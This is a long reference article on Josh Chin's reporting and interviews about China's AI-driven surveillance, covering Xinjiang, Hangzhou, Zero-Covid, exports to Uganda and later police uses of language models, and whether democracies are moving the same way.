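# Josh Chin's interviews and talks on AI surveillance in China and how democracies should respond

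## Who Josh Chin is and where he has stated his views

Josh Chin is an American journalist at the Wall Street Journal who has spent most of his career covering China. He is best known for reporting on how China's ruling Communist Party uses cameras, personal data and artificial intelligence (AI) to watch and manage the population. He and his colleague Liza Lin wrote a book on the subject, *Surveillance State*. St. Martin's Press published it on 6 September 2022, according to the Internet Archive, which hosted one of their launch talks. Much of the book is about Chinese cities and the north-western region of Xinjiang, but it also covers Uganda, where police bought a Chinese surveillance system, and New York, where police use facial recognition. Since then Chin has explained in podcasts, written interviews and public talks what he thinks these technologies do for an authoritarian government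 and how far democracies have begun to use them.

### Career

Chin comes from Utah and is Chinese on his father's side. In PBS's *Josh Chin with Evan Osnos*, a public conversation with a New Yorker writer, he recalled first seeing China on a family trip in 1991, when he was 14. He had expected something like San Francisco's Chinatown but found grey Leninist buildings and streets full of bicycles. He later returned to study Mandarin, and was in the country when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Roush (2024), in *WSJ taps Chin as senior global correspondent*, reports that he has a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing and a master's from the University of California, Berkeley, and that he worked at Global Post before joining The Wall Street Journal. Chin therefore knew China in the 1990s and 2000s, when the Communist Party was withdrawing from people's private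 lives. He told Osnos that the turning point was Xi Jinping's arrival as leader in 2012, and that from about 2015 the party was visibly intruding on them again.

Chin's work on surveillance began with a business story. In 2017, Lin was covering investment in start-ups and noticed large sums going to SenseTime, a Chinese company that sold facial-recognition software to police. The two reporters described visiting SenseTime's showroom in *Josh Chin & Liza Lin on How China Developed its 'All-Seeing' Surveillance*, an interview with Barboza (2022) for the business magazine The Wire China. Chin told the podcast host Andrea Chalupa in Gaslit Nation's *Chinese Surveillance* (2023) that the start-ups talked freely about their work with police at first because they wanted investors, but stopped doing so once the first articles appeared.

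Later that year an editor in Hong Kong heard from a friend about iris scanners at checkpoints in Xinjiang, the home of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people. Chin and a Journal videographer drove in from the neighbouring province of Gansu because they expected the authorities to spot them at an airport. They found checkpoints, banks of cameras and an internment camp. New America, a research institute, lists the resulting article, "Twelve Days in Xinjiang", among Chin's selected work. Chin told Barboza that Megha Rajagopalan of BuzzFeed had published before the Journal did. The 2017 series won the Gerald Loeb Award for international reporting in 2018. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, also credits Chin with the Dan Bolles Medal, an award for investigative journalists who stand up to intimidation. New America made him a National Fellow in 2020, while he was writing the book.

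China expelled Chin in early 2020, as Covid-19 was spreading beyond Wuhan. He told Gaslit Nation that the government objected to the headline of a Journal opinion column, although officials knew that the paper's news reporters had nothing to do with its opinion pages. The foreign ministry summoned the bureau chief and kept Chin waiting outside. The bureau chief then came out and told him that Chin and two colleagues, one of them then reporting from Wuhan, had five days to leave. Chin said that China had not expelled several reporters from one news organisation at once since the Mao era. He wrote to his Chinese friends instead of visiting them because a visit might have put them at risk. He later worked from Taiwan and Seoul.

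The expulsion came about halfway through the work on the book and limits what Chin can describe at first hand. He walked through Xinjiang's checkpoints and lived in Beijing during the first weeks of pandemic controls. He followed the later course of Zero-Covid, China's policy of suppressing every outbreak, from abroad, including the Shanghai lockdown and the nationwide protests of 2022. Lin told Gaslit Nation that she and Chin finished the reporting by telephone and on chat services they judged less closely monitored, and that they read government contracts to find which companies supplied the security agencies.

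The book relies heavily on one family for its account of life inside Xinjiang. Its opening and closing chapters follow Tahir Hamut, a Uyghur poet who reached the United States in 2017. Lin told Chan (2022), in *The State of Surveillance in China*, how the authors checked an account that few others could confirm. They had seen his neighbourhood themselves. For the rest, they interviewed him and his family repeatedly and kept only the details on which everyone consistently agreed. This guards against faulty memory and invention but cannot replace an outside witness. It also helped that Hamut had brought out a copy of the form on which police recorded how often Uyghurs prayed and whom they knew abroad.

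In December 2024 the Journal made Chin its senior global correspondent. Roush quotes Chin's description of the job: "deeply reported stories where geopolitics collide with tech, money and power". Chin expected to keep reporting a great deal on China, and he still held the post in November 2025.

### Interviews and talks

Most of Chin's public statements on surveillance date from the year after the book came out. The most reliable records of his words are transcripts that name each speaker. These include Barboza's interview, the Gaslit Nation episode, and two longer podcasts: The China Project's Sinica episode *The age of state surveillance*, which featured both authors, and Democracy Paradox's *Josh Chin on China's Surveillance State*, in which Chin appeared alone.

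Written interviews are just as reliable for exact wording. Chin alone answered questions from Mercy Kuo in *Surveillance State* (2022), a column in The Diplomat, and from the anthropologist Darren Byler in *Surveillance State*, a conversation in the Made in China Journal. Byler's piece is undated, but it discusses the protests of November 2022, and in it Chin mentions recent draft rules on facial recognition, which China's internet regulator issued in August 2023. Chan's interview, for the China Media Project, labels each answer with the speaker's name. China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Josh Chin and Liza Lin* (2022) has no such labels, so its answers can be attributed only to Chin and Lin jointly.

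Chin spoke with Evan Osnos at the Kentucky Author Forum in Louisville on 29 September 2022, according to Metacast's *Josh Chin and Evan Osnos* (2022). KET's *Josh Chin with Evan Osnos* (2022) dates the television premiere to 24 October. Quoting this conversation takes more care because the text consists of captions that often run the two voices together, and Chin starts to interview Osnos halfway through. For instance, a long passage on social media as propaganda is Osnos's, as his mention of moving from Beijing to Washington makes clear. Only remarks that the context ties firmly to Chin are safe to quote as his.

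Other appearances have a recording or a summary but no transcript. ChinaFile's *Surveillance State* (2022) is a video of a discussion with the Asia Society. Thatcher's *Josh Chin discusses his new book, "Surveillance State"* (2022) is a radio interview of under 14 minutes, and Dan Riley's *Josh Chin* is a podcast episode with short notes. There are also summaries of Carnegie Endowment's *Book Launch* (2022), Commonwealth Club's *Josh Chin and Liza Lin* (2022), CSIS's *Surveillance State* and Asia Society's *Josh Chin and John Delury on 'American Spies and Chinese Surveillance'* (2023). These summaries show little more than that Chin spoke and on what subject.

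He returned to AI in late 2025, writing about it as a contest between the U.S. and China. The Hoover Institution (2025) lists "The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything", an article he wrote with Raffaele Huang, dated 10 November. The Wall Street Journal followed with two podcast episodes, *Inside the AI Cold War Between the U.S. and China* (2025) and *China and the U.S. Are in a Race for AI Supremacy* (2025), each with a brief summary. The record of his interviews ends with these episodes, in December 2025.

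| Date | Host and interviewer | Speakers | Record | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sept 2022 | Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein | Chin, Lin | Summary | Digital utopia or police state |
| 14 Sept 2022 | Commonwealth Club, Jiayang Fan | Chin, Lin | Summary | Political control through technology |
| 15 Sept 2022 (posted) | ChinaFile and Asia Society, Jessica Batke and Orville Schell | Chin, Lin | Video | The party's use of personal data |
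| 25 Sept 2022 | The Wire China, David Barboza | Chin, Lin | Edited transcript | Origins of the system, Western suppliers |
| 29 Sept 2022 | Kentucky Author Forum, on PBS, Evan Osnos | Chin | Captions | Xinjiang, Covid, US-China relations |
| Oct 2022 | The Diplomat, Mercy Kuo | Chin | Written | Features of the surveillance state |
| 2022 | Sinica, from The China Project, Kaiser Kuo | Chin, Lin | Transcript | Xinjiang, Hangzhou, Uganda |
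| 30 Nov 2022 | China Media Project, Joyce Chan | Chin, Lin | Written, labelled | WeChat, Covid, exports |
| 1 Dec 2022 | China Leadership Monitor | Chin and Lin jointly | Written, unlabelled | Misconceptions about surveillance |
| 21 March 2023 | Democracy Paradox, Justin Kempf | Chin | Transcript | Surveillance as a way of governing |
| 9 Aug 2023 | Gaslit Nation, Andrea Chalupa | Chin, Lin | Transcript | Reporting the book, expulsion |
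| Aug 2023 or later | Made in China Journal, Darren Byler | Chin | Written | Privacy, Uganda, protest |
| 11 Nov 2025 | The Wall Street Journal, Peter Champelli | Chin | Audio | The AI race |
| 2 Dec 2025 | The Wall Street Journal, Ryan Knutson | Chin | Audio | China's AI strategy |

The dates of these interviews matter to anyone reading them as commentary on AI today. When Chin spoke to Democracy Paradox in March 2023, ChatGPT was still new, and he mentioned it only in passing. The surveillance AI he describes is mostly software that recognises faces and sorts records, and very little of it involves the language models that have dominated the field since.

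In the transcript of Barboza's interview, Lin says China has about half a million surveillance cameras. This is almost certainly a slip, perhaps for half a billion, because she told The China Project that there were more than 400 million, and Chin gave Gaslit Nation much the same figure.

### Who reported what

Chin and Lin divided the book by subject. Lin told The China Project that Chin took most of the "more sinister aspects" of state surveillance while she looked into the parts that residents found attractive. Chin said he reported on Xinjiang, Uganda, New York and Shenzhen, and on most of the high-level party politics. Lin covered Chinese and American technology companies and the city of Hangzhou, where officials use cameras and data to manage traffic and street life. They split some chapters, including the ones on privacy and on how people behave when they believe someone may be watching.

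This affects how much weight to give each remark. Chin describes Uyghur checkpoints from what he saw himself, but when he praises Hangzhou's traffic system on Democracy Paradox, he is relaying research by his co-author, Lin. The finding that American firms supplied parts for Chinese police systems also comes from Lin, who studied corporate supply chains.

Even a labelled answer shows only who replied, and that person may not have been present for the events described. Lin told Chan that a Chinese human-rights activist had warned "us" in 2017 that Xinjiang was a prelude to what would happen in the rest of China. Chin told Byler that a human-rights lawyer in Beijing gave him the same warning after his first Xinjiang trip. These are very probably the same conversation, so counting them as two independent predictions would overstate the evidence.

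Chin also speaks as a news reporter throughout, so he rarely makes explicit recommendations. When Kaiser Kuo asked him why a book on China had chapters about American policing, he replied that the authors wanted the most comprehensive picture they could get. He gave Democracy Paradox a more pointed aim, which was to help people in democracies apply the Chinese example to their own countries. He is also reluctant to forecast, and told both Chan and Byler that it was hard to say whether Chinese citizens would push back against surveillance. Readers have to infer his policy views largely from what he chooses to warn about.

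### Four terms

In the Democracy Paradox interview, Chin distinguishes *state surveillance* from a *surveillance state*, and most of his argument depends on this distinction. He says every government practices state surveillance, and he traces it back to ancient Rome. A state cannot levy taxes or distribute welfare without knowing how much money people have, and it cannot raise an army without knowing which families have young men to draft. A surveillance state goes further by deliberately making the mass collection and analysis of such information a core part of how it governs. Chin thinks China is the first major state to have done this, and perhaps the first state of any kind. Twentieth-century totalitarian rulers dreamed of scientifically managed societies, he says, but lacked the means to gather and process enough data.

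This definition depends on the purpose of surveillance as much as its quantity. Chin told Barboza that Israel uses fairly sophisticated technology to track Palestinians, but that its aim is security, whereas the Chinese party also wants to shape how people behave. So a country could install many cameras without being a surveillance state in his sense. The definition's weakness is that purposes are hard to observe from outside. Chin says the grand theory circulates mainly among senior officials and party scholars, while lower-level officials think in terms of safety and convenience, much as their counterparts elsewhere might.

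*Data fusion*, one of two technical terms that recur in what Chin says about AI, means bringing many kinds of records onto one platform so that officials can compare them quickly. He stresses that it does not necessarily involve AI. The platform in Xinjiang grew out of a military design, and people as well as software decided whom to detain.

*Computer vision* is the branch of AI that identifies what is in an image or video, such as a face or a person's way of walking. At SenseTime in 2017, the reporters watched it label passing cars and cyclists by type and colour. Police could use such labels to search hours of street footage for a protester in red trousers.

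## How AI helps the Chinese state control people, in Chin's account

### Society as an engineering problem

Chin traces the thinking behind China's surveillance state to Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who built the country's missile programme. Qian had gone to the United States on a scholarship, worked on classified military projects during the Second World War and become the first director of a jet propulsion centre at the California Institute of Technology. In 1950 federal agents accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party. He then spent several years under surveillance, much of it at home in Los Angeles, where he read about cybernetics. This new field, founded by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, studied how information can control a system such as a machine, an animal or a society. Chin gave The China Project the example of shooting down an aircraft. An engineer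 with enough data on how pilots fly can predict what a pilot will do next and aim accordingly.

Qian returned to China in the 1950s, reportedly in exchange for 11 captured American airmen. He came to believe that a government with enough data and the right tools and knowledge could engineer society as it would a missile. Chin told Democracy Paradox that the American pioneers of cybernetics had resisted applying it to society because they doubted anyone could gather good enough data. On 15 April 1989, Qian published an essay that divided society into economic, political and ideological subsystems and warned of chaos if they fell out of harmony. The reformist leader Hu Yaobang died the same day, and his death set off the Tiananmen Square protests.

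After the army crushed the protests, party leaders wanted ways to prevent another crisis. An excerpt from Chin and Lin's book in ChinaFile describes how Qian's ideas spread. The party's main academy for senior officials began teaching them. In the early 2000s the party introduced "grid management", which split neighbourhoods into squares, each with a manager who reported to the police. A project called Golden Shield then connected police bureaus by computer and created a national database with the ID number and personal details of every adult.

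According to the excerpt, Qian wrote in 1990 that no computer, then or in the future, could predict a whole society by itself, so experts from many fields would have to help build the models. Chin omits this qualification from his spoken summaries. Hvistendahl (2018) connected Qian with surveillance before Chin and Lin did, in the Science magazine article *A revered rocket scientist set in motion China's mass surveillance of its citizens*. The connection is plausible, but it is hard to know whether the party would have built much less surveillance without him.

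Kaiser Kuo, the host of The China Project's podcast, suggested that some readers would accuse Chin and his co-author of "techno-Orientalism", the habit of portraying Asian societies as naturally machine-like. Chin said this had never occurred to him. He replied that Wiener was American and that the utopian hope of managing society scientifically had precedents in Soviet Russia and East Germany. That is a good answer about where the idea came from, but Chin said it was very difficult to tell whether Chinese culture or politics had made leaders in Beijing more receptive to it. The history he recounts suggests politics, since the party took up Qian's theory after nearly losing power.

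### Xinjiang: from fingerprints to internment

In Xinjiang, police began by collecting data on people's bodies. They called in the poet Tahir Hamut and his wife, supposedly for fingerprints. Officers also took their blood, recorded their voices as they read aloud from a Uyghur newspaper, and made 3D scans of their heads so that cameras could identify them more easily.

The authorities then tracked people as they moved around. Uyghurs scanned an ID card when they left or entered their housing compound. At banks and shops, a security gate compared the card with the person's face. Police in the street could demand a phone and plug it into a scanner that searched for forbidden material. Chin told Democracy Paradox that this could be software for getting around censorship, photos of Turkish film stars or, extremely rarely, terrorist content. When Chin himself got lost in the countryside, two police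 cars boxed in his rental car. An officer explained that a camera had detected the number plate and sent an alert.

All this information went into a data fusion system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Chin and Lin told China Leadership Monitor that, to supply it with data, the government hired large numbers of low-level security staff and sent thousands of civil servants to the countryside to collect information on Uyghurs. People whom software and officials classified as threats were sent to the camps.

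Near Kashgar, Chin and his colleague found a huge floodlit prison where they had expected a camp about the size of an elementary school. A man there told them it was a school and that they should stop asking questions for their own safety. Reporters learned what happened inside from ethnic Kazakhs who crossed the border after their release in 2018. The former detainees described hours of political classes, pressure to denounce Islam, and beatings. Chin acknowledged that journalists had never been able to verify this inside the camps, but said the testimony was very consistent.

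Involving people in the sorting did not necessarily make it more careful. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) write in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that early versions of the platform wrongly classed some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow it without question.

### Hangzhou: the same tools as a public service

Chin and Lin think it is a misconception that digital surveillance in China is only about oppression. Their main counterexample is Hangzhou, which Lin reported on. The city had grown much faster than its roads, and drivers could sit in traffic jams for hours. Its "city brain", developed by the e-commerce company Alibaba, combines video from junctions with GPS data from cars to adjust the traffic lights, and alerts traffic police to accidents. Ambulance crews can turn the lights green all the way to the hospital. Lin told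 The China Project about a woman who fell into a river and got medical attention in half the time it would otherwise have taken.

Another Hangzhou system, City Eye, watches for litter and unlicensed street vendors. A local commander told the authors that his patrols had found 2,600 potential violations in six months, while the cameras had flagged 19,000. He still employed people to watch the screens only because he would have felt bad about firing them. The cameras can cover much more than the patrols, but the figures don't show how many of the 19,000 were real violations.

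Police in Hangzhou look for criminal suspects with much the same surveillance equipment as in Xinjiang. The two places differ mainly in how the authorities use it and against whom. Chin and Lin think safer and more convenient cities could give the party a new source of legitimacy as economic growth slows.

### Which parts use AI

Chin told Democracy Paradox that people tend to oversell AI, and do so even more with China because it seems distant and mysterious. The system he described there and on The China Project's podcast has roughly the following parts.

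| Part of the system | What it does | Does it use AI, according to Chin? |
|---|---|---|
| Face and gait recognition | Identifies people on camera | Yes |
| Hangzhou's city brain | Combines data to manage traffic | Yes |
| Xinjiang's data platform | Gathers and compares records | Not necessarily |
| Selection for the camps | Decides who is a threat | Partly, alongside human decisions |
| Social credit | Penalises unpaid debts and other misconduct | Hardly at all |

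Social credit, in the last row, consists mostly of court blacklists of people who have not paid debts or obeyed judgments. Someone on a list may be unable to buy a plane or high-speed rail ticket, and people who call them may hear a recorded message that they are phoning an untrustworthy person. Chin told The China Project that there is no single score, nor even a single system, and that social credit does not evaluate people's friends. Many people outside China think the government gives every citizen one score, which falls if they criticise the party, play too many video games or have unreliable friends. Chin said the government originally intended a fairly comprehensive form of social control, but the result is piecemeal.

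### Potemkin AI

Local governments encouraged such myths by boasting about what their systems could do. While researching the book, Chin and Lin kept finding state media reports of facial recognition reuniting lost children with their parents. Several turned out to be exaggerated or invented. Lin visited a Hangzhou housing compound where cameras had supposedly helped find missing children and elderly people with dementia, and spent a day asking residents whether they knew any of the families. In the management office she saw a promotional video of the system finding a lost child, and the woman at the counter told her, "Oh, that was me. And we were acting."

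The authors call this Potemkin AI, after the sham villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Chin was frustrated at first because he needed real examples for the book, but he concluded that state surveillance is as much a propaganda exercise as a technological one. The government does not need to see everyone, because people will change their behaviour if they believe it can. He compared this to the panopticon, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a circular prison whose inmates cannot tell whether the guard in the central tower is watching them.

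Chin felt the effect himself. When he landed in Tokyo after China expelled him, he felt an immense weight lift because he no longer had to wonder who was listening. The effect on a whole population is much harder to measure, since a person who keeps quiet out of fear looks the same as one who has nothing to say.

Some evidence also complicates the theory. Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg examined about 76,000 government procurement notices for ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020). Some asked for equipment that could collect information without disturbing daily life or that officials could operate remotely to keep its use hidden. If the government relied mainly on people feeling watched, it would have little reason to hide the equipment. Officials probably want both visible and hidden surveillance, depending on whether they hope to deter people or catch them.

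Exaggeration can have commercial motives too. Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reports on an exhibition in Beijing where companies said their cameras could measure suspects' vital signs and even their "core motivation". The companies were trying to impress police buyers, who would be the first people misled if such claims are false.

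### Why Chin thinks the stick works better than the carrot

Justin Kempf, the host of Democracy Paradox, argued that the camps showed how limited the surveillance was, because the authorities would have targeted far fewer people if they could tell who was dangerous. Chin agreed that it had definite limits and that nobody should exaggerate how well the party could track and control people. He said technology was much easier to use as a stick than as a carrot. A government could use it to identify and intern troublemakers or lock down a city, but understanding one person's behaviour well enough to guide it was still very difficult, and China probably had neither the technology nor the data to do that.

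Chin meant "carrot" as this subtle steering of individuals. On The China Project's podcast, he had used the word for the convenience that surveillance offers people in cities like Hangzhou. That kind of carrot already worked quite well, so his claim to Kempf makes sense only if "carrot" means steering.

Chin may have conceded too much about the camps. Kempf's argument works only if the party wanted to detain only dangerous individuals. But earlier in the same interview, Chin said the party was trying to remake the Uyghurs' cultural identity. ChinaFile also found that the authorities in Xinjiang target all members of certain ethnic and religious groups. A government with that aim might intern huge numbers of people even if its tools were precise.

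### Zero-Covid as a test

During the pandemic, some of Xinjiang's methods spread to the whole country. In early 2020 Chin's apartment complex in Beijing closed all its entrances but one, a practice that police in Xinjiang called "closed-style management". A few months later everyone needed a health code, a phone app that tracked their movements and rated their risk of infection. Chin and Lin saw a close parallel with how authorities in Xinjiang rated Uyghurs for exposure to the "ideological virus" of radical Islam.

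At first the system worked well. By November 2020 China had reported fewer than 87,000 cases and just over 4,600 deaths, while the United States had nearly 12 million cases and nearly 250,000 deaths. Nearly everyone the authors spoke to in China was happy to give up a little privacy for a fairly normal life.

Then the Omicron variant arrived and spread too fast for the system to track. Chin says the government turned its surveillance from the virus to the people. It could no longer isolate individual cases, so it locked down entire cities. In spring 2022, residents of Shanghai, one of China's richest cities, could not leave home and struggled to get food. Chin told Byler that the physical control there was even more total than in Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital. Large numbers of wealthy Han Chinese, the country's ethnic majority, were now subject to this kind of control.

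In November 2022 a fire killed people in an apartment building in Ürümqi where Uyghurs lived. Many people blamed Covid barriers for trapping the residents and delaying the fire engines, though Chin said the cause was never fully established. Vigils across the country grew into protests, which he thinks helped end Zero-Covid the following month.

These events undermined a judgement he and Lin had recently made. In an interview that China Leadership Monitor published on 1 December, they said it no longer mattered if people disagreed with Xi, because he had the tools to enforce his will. They mentioned a lone protester's banner in Beijing but not the November demonstrations, so they had probably given their answers before the demonstrations began. Within weeks the government had abandoned the policy. Chin later told Byler that there had been a limit to the control people would accept, and that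 the party had run into it.

He thinks no such limit exists in Xinjiang. The party has terrorised Uyghurs into submission, he said, and they never had the numbers or the power to resist. Even in Ürümqi the protesters were overwhelmingly Han, because Uyghurs were too afraid to join them. On this view, surveillance works there because people have seen what it leads to, including the camps.

The technology did not prevent the protests, but it helped police find protesters afterwards. Ryan and colleagues report that the authorities tracked down even those who had covered their faces and had no contact with police, visited them at home and warned them not to protest again.

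### What procurement records show

The notices that Batke and Ohlberg analysed, which run from 2004 to May 2020, support Chin's account of the scale of the effort. Authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the national total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. The phrase "human face" appeared in only one contract award in 2009 and in about 470 in 2019. Qian, Xiao and colleagues (2022) examined over 100,000 bidding documents for the New York Times investigation *China's expanding surveillance state* and found that phone-tracking devices had also become widespread.

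The notices also show a more disjointed system than Chin sometimes suggests. He told Democracy Paradox that China had good centralised systems for collecting data, and it does have a national ID database. But ChinaFile found more than 8,500 state and party bodies among the buyers and no single database holding all the surveillance data. Even an advanced local system might lose track of someone who crossed a county line. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst quoted in the study, cautioned against treating this as chaos, because the government was standardising the systems gradually over many years.

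The study found that Xinjiang used mostly the same kinds of equipment as elsewhere but aimed it at a much larger share of the population. Only Xinjiang had checkpoints every few blocks. Shawan, a mostly Han county in the region, had 484 cameras in 2017, and a feasibility study proposed 4,791 more. Seventy of the new cameras would have facial recognition, and 50 of those would go in mosques.

Procurement notices show what officials want to buy, but not necessarily what they install or how well it works. In 2017, for instance, police in Harbin asked for software to predict who might become a terrorist. The notice does not prove that anyone built software that could do this.

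### Language models since Chin's 2023 judgement

Chin said in March 2023 that China probably lacked the technology and data to understand and steer individuals. Chinese agencies have since begun to adopt large language models, which can read and summarise written records that once took officials a long time to go through. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its city brain had integrated DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Ryan and colleagues found many police bureaus making similar announcements that year. One in Gansu province said its system could analyse suspects' movements to help decide where to send officers.

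The clearest challenge to Chin's judgement comes from prisons. Fujian province's prison authority said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to map each prisoner's characteristics, communications, family background and risk assessments, to predict trends and plan "precise management and control strategies". A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan said it used the model to write individual correction plans and warn staff of unusual emotional changes. These uses are very close to what Chin thought was out of reach. But prisons already have extensive records on inmates and control their daily lives, which makes the task much easier than in a city. The announcements also don't show that the plans changed anyone's behaviour. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do, and judged in December 2025 that generative AI in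 city brains was still at a fairly early stage.

The state is also trying to monitor more people's speech. It is funding models that can analyse text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, which commercial models handle poorly. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce a new law that even forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Surveillance is also becoming easier outside government. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites an OpenAI report on banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool and analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests.

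AI systems can also delete banned posts within seconds now, although job advertisements show that companies still need human reviewers for political and cultural judgement. Chatbots can reframe a subject instead of blocking it. Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) describes a test in which an Alibaba model, given a photograph of a protest over abuses in Xinjiang, wrote that the signs contained "incorrect statements". Reframing of this kind influences what users learn without requiring any information about them individually.

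Other tools could help the authorities respond before a protest grows, which they failed to do in November 2022. A town in Shanghai's Pudong district ordered software that would raise an alarm when crowds gathered. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) found patents for similar systems, including one that would alert police as soon as an incident began to develop. Like the procurement notices, patents are better evidence of intentions than of results.

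Chin's judgement therefore needs more updating on how well the state can understand individuals than on how well it can steer them. Language models make it much easier to assemble a detailed picture of one person, at least where the records exist. There is still little evidence that the state can use such a picture to steer an ordinary citizen's behaviour.

AI may make it easier for the Chinese state to steer its own officials. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a report for the research institute RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) describe AI as a workaround for a security bureaucracy that Xi has never managed to unify. Shanghai's prosecutors already use a model that recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than the model recommends must explain why and fill in an approval form for a superior.

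## Whether democracies are moving toward similar surveillance

Chin's answer to whether Chinese surveillance is spreading depends on what the question means. He doubts that China wants to reproduce its whole system of government abroad, although it sells parts of that system. He thinks surveillance tools are spreading almost everywhere, and that China is only one of the suppliers. As for whether democracies are becoming like China, he thinks the United States still has safeguards that China lacks, but that it could lose them.

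### Uganda and Huawei

Chin's main example of Chinese surveillance exports is Uganda, where President Yoweri Museveni has held power since 1986. Chin told The China Project that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had worked in Uganda for years when it began developing safe city systems around 2015. These are packages of cameras, software and command centres for police. Huawei gave Museveni a few cameras to interest him in buying more. A year or two later, Bobi Wine, a charismatic singer turned politician, was winning over young Ugandans, and Museveni told his security chief to find a system that would give him more political control.

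Genetec, a Canadian company, also bid for the contract. Chin told Byler that the Chinese offer differed in how China sold the technology, which was not inherently better for suppressing opposition. Chin calls the Chinese ambassador an "auxiliary salesman" for the deal. In 2018, Chinese diplomats arranged for a group of Ugandan police to fly to China. The officers visited Huawei's headquarters and the Ministry of Public Security in Beijing, where Chinese police showed them how they used such systems. Uganda signed the deal soon afterwards. Chin and Lin told China Leadership Monitor that the system cost $126 million, and that Huawei later stationed employees at Ugandan police headquarters to deal with problems.

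Ugandan officials gave a different reason for buying it. In Reuters' *Uganda's cash-strapped cops spend $126 million on CCTV from Huawei* (2019), police said the cameras would reduce violent crime. Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda* traces the project to the murder of a senior police officer, Felix Kaweesi, after which Museveni ordered work to begin. Ingrid Turinawe, an opposition leader, called the cameras "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us", according to Biometric Update. Both motives may have been real, since police can use the same cameras to track murderers and political candidates.

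The most serious allegation is hacking, which did not depend on the cameras. In August 2019, Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin (2019) reported in the Journal that Huawei technicians had personally helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. In Uganda, the technicians allegedly helped the authorities get into Wine's WhatsApp and Skype accounts, according to DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019). Techweez (2019) adds that the technicians allegedly used Israeli-made spyware, and that the intrusion helped the government stop protests Wine had planned.

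Huawei and both African governments denied the allegations. Huawei accused the Journal of publishing false information and sent it a legal demand letter, and the Chinese embassy in Uganda called the report "totally groundless", according to the Nile Post. Chin has stood by the story, telling Byler as fact that Huawei employees had helped with the hacking. But he was one of the reporters who made the allegation, so his later interviews don't independently confirm it.

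Museveni won the next election, and Chin told Gaslit Nation that the system had been effective. The election result is weak evidence of that, because Museveni had been winning elections for decades before he bought the cameras. Chin also made the more modest claim that the system helped the government track opposition figures and made it harder for them to campaign, which is easier to accept.

### Push and pull

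Kaiser Kuo asked Chin and Lin whether China was pushing surveillance on other countries or they were asking for it. Chin said it was both. Museveni wanted more control, Huawei wanted the money, and Beijing wanted such systems in use abroad. Lin added that China already has so many cameras that demand at home will eventually peak, and manufacturers such as Hikvision and Dahua will need foreign customers. She said foreign sales also help the party at home, because state media present them as proof that Chinese technology has gone global.

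Chin told Mercy Kuo that money used to be the greatest barrier to state surveillance, because a government had to pay many people to operate expensive equipment. Chinese companies made the equipment affordable and helped arrange favourable loans.

To show how far the sales have spread, Chin usually cites Sheena Greitens, a scholar at the University of Texas, who found that by 2020 Chinese companies had sold state surveillance systems to at least 80 countries. The buyers included several democracies and, Chin said in CBS News' *China's buildup of the surveillance state*, local police in France and Germany. The companies claim to have sold more widely, but he and Lin could not verify this. In March 2023 he described the count as the most recent independent data and already a little old. No newer count of the same kind seems to have replaced it, so today's total may be much higher. The count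 is also a poor measure of the scale of surveillance in each country, because a purchase by one local police force can put Germany on the same list as Uganda.

### What China wants from its exports

Chin and Lin told China Leadership Monitor that no other country had come close to copying China's surveillance system. Besides the equipment, a surveillance state needs many trained people to run it and large amounts of well-organised data. They said even the United States has nothing like China's national ID database. Uganda had neither the budget nor the bureaucracy, and Chin told Byler that its use of surveillance for political control was much messier as a result.

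Chin thinks this suits Beijing well enough. He told Democracy Paradox that China wants to change global norms so that governments may use these technologies however they see fit. He compares this with "internet sovereignty", China's argument that each government should decide how the internet works within its borders. China wants other countries to be free to censor the internet as it does, but does not insist that they do so. Chin told Chan that it helps the party if many governments use surveillance for political control, even badly, because "the point is to make it normal".

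His evidence for this is mostly indirect. He points out that China offers buyers a demonstration and a tutorial but doesn't care how they use the equipment. A company interested only in money would behave much the same. The police visits to Beijing are better evidence of a political purpose, but they also help sell the equipment. Chin admitted to The China Project that it was hard to know what was in Xi's mind. Xi did ask other countries to copy a Chinese tool at least once, in November 2020, when he proposed to the G20, a group of major economies, that the rest of the world adopt China's system of digital health certificates.

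Even if Chin is wrong about Beijing's aims, a government with weak courts can misuse surveillance equipment. He told Mercy Kuo that leaders in such countries can use it to establish authoritarian rule under the guise of fighting crime. The equipment need not come from China. In Uganda, the rival bidder was Canadian and the spyware was reportedly Israeli. Chin also said that Americans helped create the global market for digital surveillance through the War on Terror.

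### American firms in China's system

China bought much of its own surveillance equipment from the West. Lin told The China Project that Cisco, Canada's Nortel and Germany's Siemens were among the companies trying to sell to Chinese police at one of the country's first public security fairs, around 2000. Sun Microsystems, a Silicon Valley computer company, helped build China's first national fingerprint database.

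Twenty years later Chinese start-ups were writing the facial-recognition software, and American companies mainly supplied components. Seagate and Western Digital made hard drives to store the video, and Intel and Nvidia made chips to train and run the software. In 2018 Chin and Lin examined a list of 37 Chinese companies that an industry association had recognised for their safe city work. About half had some supply-chain relationship with American companies, Lin told Barboza. American firms also invested in the industry. Fidelity and Silver Lake, for example, were early investors in SenseTime.

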